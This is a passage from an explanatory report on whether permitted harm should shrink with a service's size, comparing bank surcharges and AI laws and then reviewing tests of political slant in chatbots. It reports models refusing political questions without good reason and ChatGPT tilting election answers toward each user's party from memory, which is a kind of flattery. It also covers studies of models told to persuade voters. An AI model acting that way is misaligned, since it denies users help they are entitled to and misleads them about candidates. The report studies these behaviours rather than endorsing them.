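A large bank's failure can bring down other banks, but one rejection by the CV screener doesn't cause others, and its lost passes grow only in proportion to its decisions. The best argument for allowing only a smaller gap at higher volume is that a developer pays for a repair once, whereas a bank has to keep paying for its extra capital. The capital surcharge is therefore a better precedent for limits on errors that happen together, or that leave people with no alternative, than for limits that tighten with volume alone.

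### The 2026 proposal to lower the surcharge

The scores in the table are based on dollar amounts, so a bank's score goes up with inflation and economic growth even if its share of the economy stays the same. Between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024, the eight banks' scores rose by 18 percent in total. Their scores under the international method, which measures each bank's share of global totals, fell by 3 percent.

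In March 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) proposed to divide most of the weights in the score by 1.2 and then adjust them every year for US economic growth. Jones Day's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* (2026) reports that the whole proposal would lower the average surcharge from 2.7 to 2.3 percent. Under the 2015 formula, a bank with 0.4 percentage points less capital is about 20 percent more likely to fail.

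Governor Christopher Waller supported the change in a statement published by the Federal Reserve (2026), calling the existing requirements too strict because they took no account of economic growth. Governor Michael Barr declined to support the proposals in his *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals* (2026) and cast the only vote against them. He called the reductions "unnecessary and unwise" (National Mortgage News, *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*). Money and Banking also opposes the proposals in *Courting Crisis* (2026), while the Financial Services Forum complains in *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal* (2026) that they correct only part of the problem.

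At the start of December, Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, expected to finish the revision shortly, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. The next day, *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* (Walker, 2026) reported that six American banks faced higher surcharges under US rules than under the international standard.

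Adjusting for growth makes sense if the danger is a shock to the whole economy, since a larger economy can absorb a larger failure. It makes less sense for harms to individuals. If a million qualified applicants are screened out because of their group, growth in the labor market makes them a smaller share of it but does not make them better off.

### The AI Act's systemic-risk tier

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has a tier for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", based mainly on how much computation was used to train them. If training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the act presumes the model belongs in the tier, although the developer can try to show otherwise.

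All developers of general-purpose models must document them, with some exceptions for open models. Developers in the higher tier must also test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect their models from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later.

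Training computation is a poor guide to how many people a model affects. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the numbers in a model's weights) for each token of text. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would take about 7 × 10²³ operations, a fourteenth of the threshold. A company could use such a model for 100 million hiring decisions and it would still be far below the threshold, while a much larger model would exceed it even with only one customer.

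The Commission can also put a model in the tier after considering the criteria in Annex XIII of the act. These include the model's size, its training data, its performance on tests and the number of registered end users. The annex sets no threshold for end users, but a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered businesses there can use it. If 10,000 employers in the EU used one screener and were registered with the developer of the underlying model, the presumption would apply to that model, even if each employer made only ten decisions.

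Meeting one criterion isn't enough, because the Commission must also find that the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The amendments to the act that EU lawmakers worked on in 2026 mainly concerned other matters, such as when the rules for high-risk uses of AI should start.

### Revenue lines in three American states

California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure, and reserves its heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and send the state government summaries of their risk assessments. Smaller developers above the computation threshold must still publish information about new models and report critical safety incidents,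 normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires frontier-model developers with revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and report any critical incident within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as a first for a state.

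None of the three laws counts users or decisions, and none sets a numerical limit on the harm a model may do.

| Rule | What puts a company in the top tier | What the tier adds | Does permitted harm fall with size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly EU users | Risk assessment, mitigation, audits, data access | No fixed limit |
| US bank surcharge | A score for the damage a failure would do | More capital | Yes |
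| AI Act | 10²⁵ training operations, or a Commission decision | Testing, mitigation, incident reports, security | No fixed limit |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Published framework, risk summaries | No |
| RAISE Act | Frontier model and $500 million in revenue | Published framework, incident reports | No |
| SB 315 | Large frontier developer | Similar duties, plus yearly audits from 2028 | No |

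### Why lawmakers draw a line at all

One good reason for legal duties to rise with size is that a large company can spread the cost of a risk assessment over more revenue, as it can the cost of a repair. A $5 million yearly audit would take 5 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $100 million, but 0.05 percent for one that earns $10 billion. If only large companies must submit risk assessments, a regulator can also read each one more carefully, because it has perhaps 28 to read instead of 28,000.

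These are reasons for stricter duties to look for a tendency, but not by themselves for a smaller permitted one.

A size threshold gives companies a reason to stay below it. The Fed currently measures several parts of a bank's score on the last day of the year, and its 2026 proposal would use averages over the year so that banks have less reason to shrink briefly in December. One more point of score can now add half a percentage point to a bank's surcharge, but the proposal would reduce each step to a tenth of a percentage point. Legislators could similarly phase in testing duties for AI as a service grows. SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a developer can't avoid its threshold by dividing itself into subsidiaries.

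Even banks above the size threshold disagree about how to measure size. *Clash of titans* (Volkova, 2026) reports that JPMorgan and Bank of America objected to a change in how the Fed would count short-term funding, while Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley supported it.

The Fed counts a bank's incentive to shrink as a benefit of the surcharge, since a smaller bank does less damage if it fails. If a similar rule led a developer to limit an AI model's use, the model's users might move to one with a larger bias, as could also happen under a cap on each firm.

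Critics also worry that thresholds help incumbents, though they can also help small developers by exempting them from costs that would hurt them most. A developer that grows past $500 million in revenue takes on all its new duties at once, while an established rival already has the lawyers and auditors. The largest developers may also be able to advertise their audits as proof of safety. Banking had a worse version of this problem, because lenders who expected the government to rescue the largest banks charged them less interest. The Fed hoped the surcharge would offset some of that advantage.

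The more serious objection is that revenue and computation can miss the models that do the most harm. These two developers are invented:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Training operations | 2 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁴ |
| Annual revenue | $10 billion | $50 million |
| Hiring decisions about the group | 1 million | 100 million |
| Gap | 0.1 point | 1 point |
| Lost passes | 1,000 | 1 million |

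Developer A exceeds every computation and revenue threshold in the AI Act and SB 53. Developer B is below all of them, though its model causes applicants to lose 1,000 times as many passes. Revenue is a sensible measure of whether a company can afford an audit, but it doesn't show whether the company needs one, because a company that gives its model away can have little revenue and a very large number of users.

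A count of users is closer to what matters, but it can still miss a lot. Twenty services with 10 million EU users each would have 200 million in total, counting each person once per service they use, yet none would reach the DSA's threshold. A user count also doesn't show how often each person encounters a tendency. A hiring tool may have only a few thousand registered users, all employers, but judge millions of applicants.

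The equal-treatment objection also applies to exempting small firms from a standard altogether. It is weaker when every firm must meet the same standard and the largest must do more to prove that they meet it. Legislators would then use size to decide which firms must pay for audits and open their data to researchers, but not to decide whether a small firm may disadvantage an applicant because of her group.

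### Whether any AI rule reaches a mild bias

The American state laws almost certainly don't cover this kind of harm. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks or a model that escapes its developer's control. If each lost pass is worth $500, the screener's million lost passes come to $500 million. Ten million would come to $5 billion, but they still wouldn't qualify because they come from separate rejections and involve none of those dangers.

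The AI Act's systemic-risk tier is a little more promising. The act's preamble lists harmful bias and discrimination among its concerns about powerful models. But the act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a small model can have a 1-point gap too. The code of practice that developers can use to show compliance concentrates on four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Developers who follow the code must also look for other systemic risks, but a slight lean in hiring is unlikely to count as one.

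A more relevant part of the act classes AI hiring tools as high-risk, however many users they have. It requires their developers to check training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to prevent them. The act sets no minimum size for such a bias, so a 1-point gap could count. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers backed a delay to December 2027. The duties don't cover a chatbot that nobody uses for a high-risk purpose.

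The DSA has the widest reach for a popular chatbot because it requires OpenAI to assess risks that include discrimination and effects on elections. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect the assessment to consider how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources, and outside researchers will be able to request data to study the same risks. A small but consistent lean could fall within those categories. OpenAI would be the first to judge whether it matters, and the law sets no numerical threshold for the company or its auditor to measure it against.

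## How much political slant is acceptable in an assistant used by hundreds of millions

An auditor could start from OpenAI's estimate, in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses showed any sign of political bias. Eight months later, the Washington Post reported that the model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers to political questions. The models differed, but most of the gap between the two figures probably comes from what each test counted and how the testers asked their questions.

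### One response in 10,000

OpenAI's evaluation has about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, which range from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. Another model, GPT-5 thinking, graded each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased), looking for five things:

- dismissing the user's political viewpoint;
- amplifying the user's political stance;
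- giving political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side when several views are legitimate;
- refusing a political question without a good reason.

The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. Even the reference answers, which OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity, didn't score zero. The models showed little bias on neutral questions and a moderate amount on charged ones, and charged liberal questions produced the most. The score measures how biased an answer is, not which side it favors, so an assistant that amplified the views of liberals and conservatives equally would score badly even though it favored neither side overall.

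OpenAI then applied the same method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic, which is where the 0.01 percent comes from. Most of that traffic has nothing to do with politics. If only political responses can show political bias, then

biased share of political responses = biased share of all responses ÷ political share of all responses

OpenAI attributes its low rate of slanted responses, 0.01 percent of all responses, partly to the rarity of politically slanted questions. It doesn't give the share of responses that are political, so readers can't tell how common slant is among them. If 1 percent of all responses are political, 1 percent of those are slanted, but if only 0.1 percent are political, the figure is 10 percent.

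The absolute number of biased responses is easier to estimate. At the July 2025 volume of 2.5 billion prompts a day, one response in 10,000 comes to 250,000 a day. If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users still send about five prompts a day each, the number would now be around 600,000. Both figures are upper limits, because OpenAI's estimate is "less than" 0.01 percent, and both assume the rate hasn't changed. At that rate, someone who sends 1,800 prompts a year would get at most one biased response every five or six years, though people who often discuss politics would get more.

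The estimate could also miss the mildest leans. Suppose an assistant puts one party's argument first in 55 percent of its answers. A grader who read the answers one at a time would have no reason to flag any of them, because the lean would appear only in a comparison of many answers.

OpenAI also left out answers that rely on web search, because separate systems choose the sources, but such answers can be neutral in tone and still depend on one party's account of a race. NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability labels for news sites, tested seven chatbots in September 2026 and found that 48.2 percent of 168 election answers cited at least one partisan site made to look like local news. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026).

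### Other tests of the same assistants

Political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 10,007 Americans to compare pairs of answers that 24 models gave to 30 political questions, without telling them which models had written the answers. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favored Democratic views, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Respondents saw about four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's, according to Harrison's *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025). Google's and DeepSeek's models were on average indistinguishable from neutral.

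Public perception matters to a company that wants both parties to trust its product. But Hall acknowledges that people may see a wrong answer as neutral and a correct one as slanted.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of whether models treat opposite requests alike. Researchers wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts, such as a request for an essay defending Democratic healthcare policy and the same request for Republican policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers had similar depth, engagement and evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97 percent of pairs, Grok 4 on 96, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94, GPT-5 on 89 and Llama 4 on 66. In Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), two newer Claude models scored 95 and 96 percent.

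A model that argued equally well for whichever side the user chose could get a perfect score on this test and still lean left when the user didn't choose a side. The comparison between companies is also imperfect, because Anthropic tested Claude with the standing instructions from its website, which call for neutrality, and tested GPT-5 without any. The choice of grader made little difference to most scores. As graders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92 percent of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85 percent. The largest disagreement was over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed, and Claude failed, pairs in which one answer was merely that the issue was complex.

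The Washington Post's test was much harsher. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, put the questions from the study by Westwood and colleagues to six models, limited each answer to 30 words, and recorded whether it had left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 80 percent of the time and only right-leaning ones once. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the left-only shares for the others as 70 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50 for Arya (which Gab sells as a conservative model), 43 for Claude Opus 4.8, 40 for Grok 4.3 and 7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings.

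A critic who repeated the test could, but only under the Post's conditions. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?* reports what happened to the left-only share as the conditions became more realistic:

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| As the Post published it | 80% | 43.3% |
| Repeated without the 30-word limit | 62% | 16.7% |
| Repeated without any of the Post's instructions | 34% | 9.3% |
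| Also without questions on fringe positions | 15.8% | 0% |

The fringe questions included whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources, which few Republicans favor. The critic also suspected that the Post's instruction not to give "the essay" a title had affected the results, because essays usually argue for one side. That effect was within the margin of error.

An answer can mention both sides and still favor one. When the critic had other models check the last set of answers for any preference between the sides, 72.6 percent of GPT-5.5's and 29.5 percent of Claude's leaned at least somewhat left. Most of these leans were moderate, and only 10.5 percent of GPT-5.5's answers took solidly left positions. The same answers can therefore yield a figure of 15.8 or 72.6 percent, depending on whether a lean means leaving out the other side or presenting it as less convincing.

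Forum AI used an even broader standard when it put more than 3,100 questions about the news to four chatbots in 2026. It found that answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90 percent of the time, according to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Because that figure combines three kinds of failure, it doesn't show how often answers were slanted. When the answers were biased, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left and Grok mostly leaned right.

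The tests' results are more consistent on which companies' models lean most than on how much they lean. Google's models did best in the perception study, Anthropic's test and the Post's test, and OpenAI's did worst or second worst in all three. This consistency is weaker evidence because the Post reused the perception study's questions. Despite the shared questions, DeepSeek's models went from roughly neutral in the perception study to 70 percent left-only in the Post's test, which could reflect newer models, shorter answers or the change of judge.

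### Slant that follows the user

All these tests used accounts or software connections with no history, but ChatGPT can draw on real users' past conversations when it answers. Princeton researchers studied this effect in the last four days before the November 2026 midterms and published early results in the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). They recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. Each user's account received the same election questions four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Two models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, scored the slant of each answer on a seven-point scale from −3 (most pro-Democratic) to +3 (most pro-Republican), without being told which answers had used memory.

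With memory on, ChatGPT's answers moved an average of 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own party. That is about 0.08 points on the seven-point scale, as if one answer in twelve had moved by a full point. The slant came mainly from what the answers emphasized. ChatGPT told users outright how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

The researchers also say that personalized answers contain more partisan slant. Their evidence is that an answer with memory and one without differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory did. This shows that memory changes the slant, but not that it moves answers away from neutral. In one of their examples, a Republican in Ohio got an answer rated −1.5 with memory off and 0 with it on, which was closer to both the user's party and neutral. A Democrat in Michigan went from 0 to −3.

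A lean toward each user's party can disappear from a national average. Suppose an assistant has equal numbers of Democratic and Republican users and would be neutral without its lean:

| Type of lean | Democrats' answers | Republicans' answers | Average slant | Average distance from neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same for everyone | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.08 |
| Toward each user's party | −0.08 | +0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |

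Someone who wants to limit the assistant's effect on election results would object mainly to the first lean, while someone who thinks each user is owed a fair account of the candidates would object equally to both. How far the second lean cancels out also depends on who uses the assistant. If 60 percent of its users were Democrats, the second lean would average about −0.016, a fifth the size of the first.

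The second lean could still do harm by giving neighbors different pictures of the same electoral race, which an average would not show. But the sample is small and unusual, consisting of 160 people who agreed to install a recording tool, and the researchers warn that their numbers may change.

### From slant to votes

Two large studies in 2025 showed that AI can change political opinions when told to. In the one published in *Nature*, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. The models changed opponents'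 minds more than they strengthened supporters' views, so an assistant that leans toward each user's own party may win fewer votes than one that leans the same way for everyone.

The other study, in *Science*, was much larger. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. The average conversation lasted about nine minutes and moved opinions by 9.4 points. For one model, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained after a month. Models persuaded best when they supplied many factual claims. A slanted answer would also work through the choice of which facts to include, so this finding makes it more plausible that ordinary slant affects opinions.

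Neither study measured that effect. The models had instructions to persuade, and in the *Nature* experiments participants knew it, according to Nature Asia (2025). An ordinary answer is usually closer to a short written message than to a nine-minute debate. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with two of the models were 41 and 52 percent more persuasive than 200-word messages by the same models, and even those messages argued openly for one side. Participants in the *Nature* and *Science* studies also heard from only one source at a time, whereas voters hear from campaigns, friends and the news.

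Four things determine whether a slant changes an election: how many voters encounter it, how much it persuades them, how much of the effect lasts until they vote, and how close the race is. The first three give

votes switched = voters × share exposed × change in the chance of voting for the favored side × share of the change that lasts

Each switched vote changes the margin by two, since one candidate loses it and the other gains it.

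Surveys give some idea of exposure. The Princeton researchers note that between 8 and 40 percent of American adults have used AI for election information, depending on how the question is worded. But those figures cover all assistants and don't show how many people asked about a particular race. The only figures here on how long an effect lasts come from experiments with deliberate persuasion, and the margin of a race isn't known until the votes are counted.

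The largest gap in the evidence is how much ordinary answers persuade people. For a state with 5 million voters, the table uses the 2.5-point effect from the *Nature* experiment and an invented 0.25-point effect for an assistant that nobody told to persuade. It assumes that each one-point shift in support changes the chance of voting for the candidate by one percentage point, and that a third of the effect lasts.

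| Share of voters exposed | Change per exposed voter | Votes switched | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.25 points | 330 | 670 |
| 40% | 0.25 points | 1,700 | 3,300 |
| 8% | 2.5 points | 3,300 | 6,700 |
| 40% | 2.5 points | 17,000 | 33,000 |

Only the effect in the last row would overturn a lead of 20,000 votes, and it requires every exposed voter to have the equivalent of a one-sided conversation in the same direction. The effect in the first row would matter only in an extremely close race.

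Even so, a cap on total harm suits elections better than hiring, because elections have fixed margins. Suppose a regulator wants the assistant to change the margin by no more than 1,000 votes in a two-sided race, where each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two. With 400,000 voters exposed, the assistant could raise each one's chance of voting for the favored side by up to 0.125 percentage points. With 2 million exposed, the limit would be 0.025 points. Elections are also the strongest case for the worry in Claude's constitution that small nudges across many users could have an outsized effect.

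But nobody could check whether an assistant met the lower limit. Unless researchers could predict most of the votes beforehand, an experiment would need around 7 million voters in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of 0.075 percentage points in how people vote. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had about 77,000 participants in total. A regulator would therefore have to limit the slant in the answers and guess at its effect on votes.

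### Where neutral is

A limit on slant has to be measured from a neutral point, and people disagree about where that is. Schaul reports that many scholars think political neutrality is impossible because a middle position is still a position and tends to help whichever side is stronger. Harrison similarly worries that neutral answers could reinforce the status quo. The neutral point also shifts over time. The critic of the Post's test points out that support for birthright citizenship now looks left-leaning, although most conservatives shared it until recently.

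The critic argues that there is ample evidence that tariffs tend to do harm, so a model that reports this evidence will seem to lean left while the Republican Party favors tariffs. Giving both sides equal space would avoid that appearance but could mislead the user. In the Post's test, only Gemini offered an argument for conquering territory, which made it the most balanced model by the Post's measure. Whether that is a merit depends on whether one thinks every question has two sides worth presenting.

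Anthropic concedes there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias". Researchers can, without agreeing on the center, still tell that one model leans further than another or that an update has moved a model to the left. They can also test whether a model gives equal help with mirror-image requests, though they must agree on which requests are mirror images.

Disagreement between tests of political slant is a strong reason not to shrink the limit on slant in proportion to the number of users. Removing a word limit changed GPT-5.5's left-only share by about 18 points, and changing the definition of a lean changed the result by over 50. If ChatGPT were allowed only a twentieth of Claude's slant because it has about twenty times as many users, its compliance would depend more on the choice of test than on how either model behaves. A regulator could more sensibly require the larger service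 to pass several different tests and publish the results.

### Zero, roughly neutral, or a choice

OpenAI's stated aim is the strictest, that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction". That aim doesn't depend on deployment volume, and it gives the company a reason to keep improving. But zero slant would be unworkable as a limit, since OpenAI's own model answers don't meet it. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* argues that the way developers train these models makes it impossible to eliminate political bias entirely. Refusing to discuss politics, as Gemini and Claude repeatedly did when Brookings gave them political quizzes, doesn't solve the problem either, because OpenAI's evaluation counts an unjustified refusal as bias.

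Approximate neutrality is more practical than exact neutrality. Users seem to want it, since Hall told Schaul that people preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their own party's views. Westwood and colleagues found that a short instruction to be neutral significantly reduced the slant that people perceived, especially among Republicans, so a developer with a billion users has little excuse for not trying one. But the instruction can make every answer longer or vaguer, and that drawback grows with use, so the case for it is weaker on questions with a well-supported answer.

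Others would let users choose the slant. Sam Altman said in 2023 that OpenAI would try to make ChatGPT's default as neutral as possible, but that personalization was the solution because people mean different things by "neutral". Someone who asks for a conservative assistant has little reason to object when it is conservative. But the users in the Princeton study hadn't asked for a slant. ChatGPT's answers changed because of what it remembered about them, and a user who doesn't know that hasn't chosen it. Even when users do choose, other voters can still object, because they have to live with the result of the election.

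Hall has suggested that companies could offer assistants with different political views, so that no company appears to dictate values to everyone. He also worries that people would choose assistants that tell them only what they already believe. *AI's Political Architecture* describes how this could lead to either healthy competition among informed viewpoints or a media system that a few billionaires control.

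Variety among assistants would reduce their effect on elections if their leans were independent. If ten assistants had the same number of users and each leaned one point left or right at random, their average lean would typically be about 0.3 points. If all ten leaned left, it would be a full point. Real assistants look more like the second case. All six models in the Post's test gave left-only answers more often than right-only ones, including the two whose makers market them as alternatives to liberal AI. A voter who consults a second assistant may therefore get the same slant again. And as long as one assistant has a large share of the users, its lean dominates the average. People who rely on variety therefore have a reason to hold the largest assistant to a stricter standard, but that reason depends on its market share, not its total number of responses.

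### The federal rules on neutrality

President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, covers accuracy and admitting uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to put both principles into their contracts and gave them until March 2026 to update their buying procedures.

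The order forbids developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A developer could therefore sell the government an assistant with an openly disclosed slant. It is less clear whether the order covers slant that training produced by accident, because its general demand for neutrality seems to apply but its specific ban is limited to intentional slant.

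The order and the budget office's guidance set no numerical limit and don't tie the standard to how many people use the model. *AI's Political Architecture* criticizes the federal effort for not explaining how to define or measure ideological bias, or how to avoid government censorship. Without a definition, a company could cite its 95 percent score for even-handedness while an official cited the Post's 43 percent for a model from the same company.

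That leaves officials a lot of discretion. Schaul reports that some Democrats fear the order will push AI to the right. The critic of the Post's test worries that exaggerated claims of left-wing bias could help the government coerce companies into favoring the president. The pressure may already reach beyond federal contracts. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic publicized Claude's neutrality as the administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". If a company changes its main model to satisfy a federal buyer, everyone else's answers may change too, although the procurement rules give the public no right to a neutral assistant.
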